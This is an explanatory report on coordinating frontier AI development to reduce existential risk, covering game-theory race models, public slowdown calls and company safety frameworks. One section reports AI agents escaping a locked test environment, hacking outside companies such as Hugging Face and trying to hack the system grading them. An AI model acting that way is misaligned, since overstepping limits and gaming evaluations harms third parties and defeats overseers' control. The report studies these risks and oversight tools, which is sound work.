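# Coordinating AI Development to Reduce Existential Risk: Talks, Contracts, Laws and Treaties

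## Why AI developers race, and what a solution must do

Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that train AI models at or near the most capable level. Each may prefer that the whole field go more carefully, and in September 2026 the heads of several American developers publicly called for a slower pace. But each also has reason to hurry as long as the others might do so. Economists call this a coordination problem, in which separate choices leave all parties worse off than a joint choice would. Proposed remedies range from open letters and company policies to contracts, statutes and treaties. Which of these could work depends on why developers race. Basic game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, provides much of the answer.

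Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Most of the worry concerns loss of control, in which a system that outdoes people at planning, hacking and research pursues aims its makers never intended, and nobody can correct it or shut it down. Misuse could also lead to catastrophe, for instance if a group designs a pathogen with an AI's help, and so could a war between states that fear falling behind. Nobody knows how likely any of this is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. These figures are educated guesses, but they show that the worry is common among people who work on the technology.

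Many researchers think the matter is urgent because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and it remained theoretical for half a century. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Conitzer (2026) reports giving an ordinary AI model a single high-level instruction to train a new language model from scratch, which it did without further help. The new model was weak, but Conitzer takes this as evidence that AI can carry out many of the steps, and leaves open whether it could supply radically new ideas. The process might also stall. If it did accelerate, a lead of a few months could become permanent, which makes winning look more valuable. Everyone else would also have less time to notice a breach of an agreement and respond.

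### Who gains from speed and who pays for it

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) starts from the fact that careful product development takes time and money. A company that takes less care reaches the market sooner, and the first company there can lock in customers and buy up scarce chips, data and talent. The company keeps those gains, while much of the harm from a failure falls on bystanders and on future generations, who cannot sue. Even a liable company can lose no more than it owns, so it does not factor in damage beyond that amount.

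Drug companies also compete to be first, without racing to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure penalize drug companies for unsafe products. With AI, buyers can hardly judge how safe a model is, and regulators struggle to. So when one company cuts testing, its rivals are under pressure to do the same, and they all end up in the same place in the race with more dangerous products. This argument assumes that being first is a substantial advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants often do better in other industries, and if that holds for AI, companies have less reason to cut testing.

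### Two developers and one prize

In an invented example, two developers compete for a prize worth 100, which stands for the profit and influence that advanced AI will bring. Each decides whether to go slowly or to race, without knowing the other's decision.

- If both go slowly, each expects half the prize, and the chance of catastrophe is 2%.
- If only one races, it expects 80% of the prize and leaves 20% to the other, and the chance of catastrophe is 15%.
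- If both race, each again expects half, and the chance is 20%.

If a catastrophe happens, nobody gets any of the prize and each developer loses an amount L. A developer's payoff is therefore its expected share of the prize times the chance of no catastrophe, minus L times the chance of one.

| Situation | Payoff | L = 100 | L = 300 | L = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer, if both go slowly | 0.98 × 50 − 0.02L = 49 − 0.02L | 47 | 43 | 39 |
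| The racer, if only one races | 0.85 × 80 − 0.15L = 68 − 0.15L | 53 | 23 | −7 |
| The slow developer, if the other races | 0.85 × 20 − 0.15L = 17 − 0.15L | 2 | −28 | −58 |
| Each developer, if both race | 0.80 × 50 − 0.20L = 40 − 0.20L | 20 | −20 | −60 |

At L = 100, a developer whose rival goes slowly gets 53 by racing and 47 by going slowly. If the rival races, the developer gets 20 by racing and 2 by going slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 20 each, when they could have had 47 each by going slowly.

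At L = 300, the best choice depends on what the rival does. Against a slow developer, going slowly yields 43 and racing only 23. Against a racer, going slowly yields −28 and racing −20, because the danger already exists and racing at least improves the chance of winning. Each party therefore prefers to go slowly if and only if it expects the other to do so. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. At L = 500, going slowly is better even against a racer (−58 versus −60), so the conflict disappears.

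Against a slow rival, racing is better than going slowly when 68 − 0.15L exceeds 49 − 0.02L, that is, when L is below 19/0.13 (about 146). Against a racing rival, it is better when 40 − 0.20L exceeds 17 − 0.15L, that is, when L is below 23/0.05 (460). So the example is a prisoner's dilemma up to 146 and an assurance game from there to 460. Above 460, going slowly is best whatever the rival does.

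These games need different tools. In the prisoner's dilemma at L = 100, a promise achieves little, because a developer that fully believes its rival's promise still gains 6 by defecting (breaking an agreement or racing while others hold back). A tool has to remove that gain. A penalty above 6 makes going slowly the best response to a slow rival, but two developers who distrust each other could still both race. A penalty above 18 makes going slowly the best response to a racing rival too. These thresholds apply to the *expected* penalty, so if inspectors catch only half of those who race, the penalties for those caught must exceed 12 and 36 instead.

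In the assurance game, a developer will go slowly if it is confident enough that its rival will too, so no penalty is strictly necessary. At L = 300, going slowly is the better bet if a developer thinks the chance that its rival will go slowly is above two in seven, or about 29%. At L = 200, the threshold is 65%. Verification, which lets parties check that others do what they promised, can provide that confidence.

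L is also a belief, and it covers only the developer's own losses. A company that expects bankruptcy to cap its losses may act as if L = 100 even when society would lose immeasurably more. Because L is a belief, evidence that changes developers' minds about the danger can change which game they are playing, provided both sides see it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the think tank RAND, derive a similar switch for two countries, which happens when the shared harm from a risky system exceeds what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. They add that the incentives lead to cooperation only if both countries know that they share this assessment and can verify each other's commitments.

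### How far the example holds

The assurance game depends on the assumption that the second racer adds little danger. One racer raises the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 15%, and a second raises it only to 20%. If the second racer added as much risk as the first, the chance would be 28%, both boundaries would be 146, and there would be no assurance game. Conitzer finds the same contrast in a simpler model of two parties deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement. If the risks add up, each party has one best choice whatever the other does, but if one process is as dangerous as two, a stag hunt arises. Conitzer suggests that the truth is probably somewhere in between.

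Fear of losing also matters, but how much depends on the kind of agreement. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, sets out a model in which the switch to a stag hunt depends on how bad doom is compared with winning, and not on how bad it is to lose to a rival. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of doom is enough to cause the switch. But in that model mutual restraint means that nobody builds the technology, so nobody loses the race. That fits a pause, which is a temporary stop to the training, development or release of some class of models. It does not fit pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. In the two-developer example, somebody still wins when both go slowly. If losing leaves a developer 100 worse off, on top of missing the prize, the boundaries rise from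 146 and 460 to about 392 and 1,020. So a state that dreads a rival's victory may find an agreement to slow down harder to keep than an agreement to stop.

Real rivals are also unequal. Roussel and colleagues give one state a head start and find, besides the three situations above, a fourth in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees this as its only chance to overtake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same pressure on the trailing player. A tool that works on the leader may therefore fail with the developer in second place.

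Finally, developers can change their speed over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. There is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. The model again has three regions. When risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern from which no firm gains by departing alone). When risk is moderate, racing and pacing are both equilibria. When risk is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but all-out racing is not. Faster safety research and greater patience both favour pacing.

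Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can hide its internal progress for some time before release. The longer a cheating firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. At moderate risk, pacing collapses if this delay exceeds a certain length. As a remedy, they suggest an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer, who would report progress before release.

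### The race to the precipice

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

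Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that shaves a small amount ε off its safety raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. Against that, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that event it now runs an extra risk ε. The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), and the risk of disaster is

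1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk. A larger μ lowers it, because winning then depends mainly on capability, and teams gain little by cutting corners on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. At μ = 1 their formulas give these chances of disaster:

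| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to catch up, and a leader that can see a close second cuts corners to stay in front. Adding teams increases the risk, with one exception. When capability matters a good deal and each team knows only its own, extra teams reduce the risk because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

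The result about information can be reconciled with Fudenberg and Koh's case for openness because the two models describe different situations. Teams in the 2013 model choose once and have no agreement to enforce, so news about a rival's strength can only change how much risk they take. Firms in the 2026 model can respond to what they see, and the prospect of a response deters cheating. This suggests that designers of a verification scheme should take some care over what it reveals. Proof that a rival is keeping its word helps, but continual updates on who is ahead may do harm, at least where no agreement exists.

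A second limit of the 2013 model is that it never treats disaster as worse than a hated rival's victory. That corresponds roughly to a very low L, where everyone races, so the model shows how reckless a race becomes but is little help in judging whether an agreement could hold. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the 2013 model on the effect of adding competitors. In the newer model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed, and above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them.

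### What favours cooperation

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make a developer more willing to cooperate. In the example at L = 100 they correspond to the following:

- High trust: the probability that a developer assigns to its rival's going slowly.
- Shared upside: the 47 that each gets when both go slowly. Higher is better.
- Low exposure: the 2 that a slow developer gets when the other races. Again, higher is better.
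- Low advantage: the 53 that the lone racer gets. Lower is better.
- Shared downside: the 20 that each gets when both race. Lower is better, because it makes a general race less attractive.

In a prisoner's dilemma, only a larger shared upside or a smaller advantage from cheating can make mutual restraint stable. As long as the lone racer's payoff of 53 exceeds the 47 for mutual restraint, a developer does better by racing even if it fully trusts the other to hold back. Reducing the loss to a developer that gets cheated does not change this. Trust, exposure and the shared downside matter in an assurance game, where mutual restraint is already stable and the difficulty is reaching it. Askell and colleagues point out that every change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but only some of the changes that solve a stag hunt would solve a prisoner's dilemma.

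They also stress that this kind of cooperation leaves competition largely intact. Developers who agree on a level of safety can still compete over products and customers.

### The careless rival

Many people who accept all this still think racing is right. They argue that if a reckless developer or a hostile state will keep going anyway, the world is safer when a careful developer builds advanced AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case at length in a 2024 essay, with China as the rival. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected in 2025 that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

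The argument follows from its premises, as a variant of the example shows. Suppose that a developer's system fails 2% of the time if it doesn't race, and that racing raises this to 10% for a careful developer and 30% for a careless one. A lone racer still wins 80% of the time. If only the careless developer races, the chance of catastrophe is 24.4%. If both race, it falls to 20%, so a careful developer who cares only about avoiding catastrophe should race too.

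But this assumes that the rival will race. If the careless developer would have gone slowly, the careful one raises the risk from 2% to 8.4% by racing. On these numbers, the careful developer should race only if it is more than about 59% sure that the rival will race regardless. Its own decision also affects that probability. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and so helps create the situation that is supposed to justify it. Each developer can also sincerely believe that it is the careful one.

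Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, then a race to build it also risks a great-power war and a loss of control. States that put survival first would then face a problem of trust, and racing would not always be their best choice. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that at most one party can win, and it may not be the one that sees itself as responsible.

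Conitzer illustrates the belief that the other side will do it anyway with two neighbours who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one will light candles regardless, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark, so both lighting candles is an equilibrium. It is also absurd, and Conitzer's best explanation for how anyone ends up there is that they formed the habit when the candles were small.

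These replies do not defeat the argument when the rival is set on racing and nothing will change its mind. In that case, holding back alone has a downside and may not improve safety. But the replies do show that the argument depends heavily on a guess about the rival, and that a tool that changes the rival's choice is worth far more than one that restrains only developers already willing to hold back.

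### Six questions for any tool

The games and models above suggest what to ask of a pledge, a contract, a law or a treaty.

1. Whom does it bind? One developer's promise leaves its rival's incentives where they were, unless the rival was only waiting for reassurance.
2. What triggers action? A rule may apply above a compute threshold (an amount of training computation), when a model shows some dangerous ability, or once enough others have signed. A vague trigger lets each party decide for itself that the moment has not come.
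3. Who checks? Developers can check themselves, or they can admit an auditor, a government or each other. The answer fixes how likely a cheat is to get caught.
4. What does defection cost? In the prisoner's dilemma at L = 100 the expected cost must exceed 6 to protect an existing agreement and 18 to make restraint safe for a developer that trusts nobody. Bad publicity might reach such a level, and so might a penalty clause in a contract, but somebody has to make the case for each.
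5. Who stays outside? If a third developer races, two that keep their word both sit in the slow developer's chair. Outsiders also give insiders a reason to leave.
6. How fast can it act? A cheat's lead grows for as long as nobody notices and for as long as the response takes. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a procedure that needs a year may deliver its verdict on a race that has already ended.

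## Public calls to slow down, from 2023 to 2026

The easiest tool to use is a public call for everyone to slow down. It binds nobody and carries no penalty, so it does badly on most of the six questions. It can still matter, because developers in an assurance game race when they doubt each other, and public statements can sometimes remove that doubt.

### When talk can change behaviour

Game theorists use "cheap talk" to mean statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up and that nobody can enforce. In the two-developer example at L = 100, cheap talk is useless because a developer does better by racing even if it believes its rival's promise. At L = 300, if both promise restraint and each trusts the other's promise, neither has a reason to break its own.

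Neither developer can see the other's L. Suppose each privately estimates its loss at 300 but thinks there is an 80% chance that the other is a careless developer with L = 100, which would race no matter what. Each then puts the chance of a slow rival at 20% or less. That is below the 29% threshold, so both race and get −20 instead of the 43 they would get if both slowed down, even though neither is careless.

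Telling only one developer that the other is worried is not enough. If developer A learns in confidence that B is worried too, B still thinks A is a careless rival and plans to race, and A can work this out. They lack common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other is worried, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. Public statements are good at creating it because everyone can see that everyone else has read them.

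But a careless developer has reason to make the same statement. With L = 100, it gets 53 if a worried rival believes the statement and slows down, and 20 if the rival races, so a successful bluff is worth 33. For a sincere developer with L = 300, being believed is worth 63, the difference between 43 and −20. Giving up between 33 and 63 to be believed would therefore be worthwhile for a sincere developer but not for a bluffer, so a listener learns more from such a sacrifice than from a statement alone.

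### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter to all AI developers. The signatories asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No developer did. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

Many of the best-known signatories were academics and others outside the leading companies, so a developer could learn little from the signatures about what its rivals believed. The heads of those companies may also have thought the danger too remote to justify a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a slowdown "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant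 degree, and Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

That is a fair point about laboratory research, but it comes from the head of a company that would have had to stop. It also leaves out work that didn't require dangerous models, such as designing ways to verify a slowdown. Three years later, Amodei and many others signed a statement saying that the world still lacked the tools to control the pace of AI development.

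### "Pacing the Frontier"

By 2026, some calls came from AI companies and their employees. On 4 June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warn that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They add that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone.

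The signatories' only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. He also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms for it before the government got involved.

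The signatories avoid asking for a pause, and many of them do not want one now. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collects their explanations in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Daniel Eth, who writes on AI safety, compares a pause to braking, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto the car. Drake Thomas of Anthropic is far more worried, putting the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at roughly 40%, but he still thought the text was probably close to the best available at that level of consensus.

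So people with very different fears could all sign the statement. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped with the wording, though Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) records him telling reporters that he "wouldn't use the word deceleration". This breadth makes the statement less informative. Signing commits no employer to anything, and a rival can infer only that the signatories take the danger seriously enough to want an option, not that their employers would ever use it.

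Some thought this far too little. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, denies that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Irving thinks the situation is so dangerous that nobody at a frontier developer should be doing capabilities research, and that if one developer stops, others will find it easier to stop too. In the two-developer example, the claim that nobody should do this research requires L above 460, where going slowly is best even against a racer, while the claim that one developer's stopping makes it easier for others requires only an assurance game, which starts at L = 146. Mowshowitz did not think the danger had reached the level Irving described, but was much less sure of that than he had been two weeks earlier.

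Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoting their companies' published promises to halt development under dangerous conditions and telling them to keep those promises. Such promises can become harder to break if enough people hold the companies to them.

### The Hugging Face incident and Amodei's essay

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training. The admission embarrassed OpenAI, which is a reason to give it more weight than an ordinary warning.

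Alarm grew over the following weeks. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). An Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned about the threat to humanity.

Amodei had previously dismissed substantially slowing the technology as untenable, because the recipe for building it is simple and authoritarian states would carry on. In his essay of 12 September, he gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed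 themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

That forecast is one executive's judgment, but the incident is evidence, and every developer could see it at the same time. Amodei urges each developer to act as if it had happened at their own company, and notes that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents. In terms of the two-developer example, an event like this can raise everyone's L and let everyone know that it has risen.

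Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that outsiders can check its safety practices. Anthropic commits to this whatever its rivals do.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that this is possible and that they can verify compliance.

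Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China's, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The plan's first two steps could therefore gain a limited amount of time, and a longer slowdown depends on the third.

### What the rivals promised

The heads of three rival developers endorsed the essay within nine hours. The table shows separately what each man agreed with and what he promised.

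| Who | Agreed with | Promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | His own three steps | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | A team from the nonprofit METR began work in October |
| Altman, OpenAI | The need to "pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators at OpenAI; no stock market listing in 2026 | A pilot with four outside organisations, announced in November |
| Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific | No promise to check |
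| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction, with details still to work out | Nothing specific | No promise to check |

Altman went further than Musk or Hassabis. He called the evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Putting off the listing also looks more like a costly gesture than a social media post does. Altman said that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company, but a company can have other reasons to delay a share sale, so a rival should not read too much into the delay.

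Anthropic has begun to do what it promised. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that METR's team has started to receive employee-like access and will publish its results. OpenAI has delivered less. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026), the research organisation Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors, describes a six-week pilot on OpenAI's premises that covers only the company's internal alignment evaluations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot because it was voluntary, but judges that it does not meet Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree.

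None of these promises requires anyone to train models more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators could help a later agreement hold. The discussions of September 2026 led to early work on verification, but there was not yet an agreed speed limit to enforce.

### Should this be easy?

Five months before the essay, Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questioned why a pause would be hard to coordinate. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all warn of a huge and imminent risk while taking part in the race, and she describes them as rich, powerful and clever. If they talked and agreed on a mutual pause, she doubts they would fail to win over the other people they needed or to work out verification. She counts China's leader among those people and is equally doubtful that he would be an obstacle, asking whether none of the chief executives has his phone number or whether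 they have nothing he wants.

A short list of names makes common knowledge easier to reach. But even the two developers in the earlier example still race at L = 100, so Grace's argument requires a high L as well as a small group. She can fairly answer that these men keep saying the danger is enormous. In that case, either they don't act on what they say, or something other than their own preferences keeps them from slowing down.

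*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law may forbid competitors to agree on a pause. Chief executives also answer to investors, and Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI. The four also do not control every developer, since Grace's list does not include Meta or the Chinese companies.

Events in September 2026 tested part of the argument. The four found a common direction in a single day, which suggests that Grace was right to doubt that agreement among them was out of reach. Two months later, one of the two companies that had promised something concrete was starting a short pilot. Her question remains partly open, though, because she asked about a joint decision to pause, which she thinks the four could easily reach. At least one of them doesn't want a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace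 the Frontier, Part 2*, calls it both infeasible and undesirable.

### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, objects to letting these men decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei is sincere and that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company can revise any part that gets in its way.

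Karpf's main example is the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and backs the requirement with heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who earn a fraction of what Anthropic's own staff earn will end up applying for jobs there, or the company will outmatch them. He expects their relationship with the company to be closer to the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

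One early result supports part of this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had been made, which a captured auditor would not have been able to do. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this reason some support, because teams in the model take more risks when they know more about capabilities. But an outsider cannot tell whether a particular redaction protects the public or a commercial lead.

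David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in the companies' own favour. Although Karpf wants the state to act and Sacks wants the companies to go first, both treat the September statements as talk without commitment.

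Amodei bases his case for acting before the law does on what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that a company that adopts a responsible practice shows that the practice is possible and attracts staff who care about it. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies almost always become more interested in it. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. In the example at L = 100, such rewards work like a penalty for racing and would have to exceed the same thresholds of 6 and 18. Recruits may well reward a company for letting in evaluators, but it is less certain that they would reward it that much for falling behind.

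Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example draws others into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to the top, and that this is not worth it if the top is still not safe enough. In addition to relying on example, Amodei calls on governments in the September essay to make other frontier developers match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators, and in November he published an outline for legislation.

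## Company safety frameworks and unilateral pauses

Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is one of many that developers have made on their own. Most of the others are in safety frameworks, published policies in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities would require extra safeguards or a halt. Frameworks have definite triggers, which most public calls to slow down lack. But the developer that makes the promises also runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the framework.

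### From threshold to halt

Most frameworks follow the same steps:

1. The developer describes a capability that would make a model dangerous. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to give significant help to people with an undergraduate science degree who want to make a biological weapon.
2. Staff test new models for that capability.
3. If a model has it, or may have it, the developer must have certain safeguards in place. Examples are filters that block dangerous answers, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.
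4. If a safeguard is missing, the developer holds back the model or stops training it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of danger, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

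Testing and safeguards cost money, but a developer that halts can fall behind its competitors. Anthropic has also changed its promise to halt more than any other part of its framework.

### What became of Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

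The early revisions kept that promise but loosened some of the procedures around it. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, and replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from the threshold. It also added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research. In its running history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits to small lapses in the first year. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company concluded that it needed to track compliance better and make its rules more flexible.

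On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research, but that it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its safety framework, without the promise to stop. The timing doesn't prove why Anthropic dropped the promise, but it illustrates a weakness of all such promises, which are easy to make while the threshold is far away and become hard to keep just when they might start to constrain the company.

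Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

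| Earlier promise | Position in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Dropped in February 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on its rivals |
| Strong safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons | Kept. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve them |
| Security that could stop even well-resourced thieves | Now a recommendation to the whole industry |
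| To define the tests for the next safety level by the time it builds models at the current one | Dropped in March 2025 |
| A report on sabotage risk for each model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5 | Kept for Opus 4.6. General risk reports now cover the subject every three to six months |

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, although the think tank's initial reaction to the new version was rather negative. Others felt misled, including one participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, who recalls that Anthropic employees never described the policy as depending on what other companies did. Anthropic's own wording largely supports this, since version 3.4 describes the earlier commitment as made "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". However, *The Coordination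 Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that Anthropic had allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, pushed for the change. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky thinks specific commitments were a mistake and public goals work better. He may be right that rigid rules become outdated in a fast-moving field. But in an assurance game, a promise is useful because rivals can rely on it, and they have all now seen Anthropic withdraw one.

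### Promises that depend on rivals

In place of the old promise, Anthropic has made three that depend on its competitors:

- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead:** when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as it needs to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
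- **If all its competitors are careful:** when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match them, and delay if necessary.
- **If a competitor finds a better safeguard:** when Anthropic could copy it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

The definition of "highly capable" requires either that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that steady progress does not count, even if it would be far slower without AI's help. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That is a reasonable definition, but it means an acceleration may already be under way when the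 promises take effect.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors suits an assurance game, but the company requires strong evidence about every one of them. In the two-developer example at L = 300, a 29% chance that the rival will go slowly is enough to justify going slowly too. A developer that waits for 90% confidence behaves as if L were about 159, just above 146, where the assurance game begins. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could wait for the others indefinitely.

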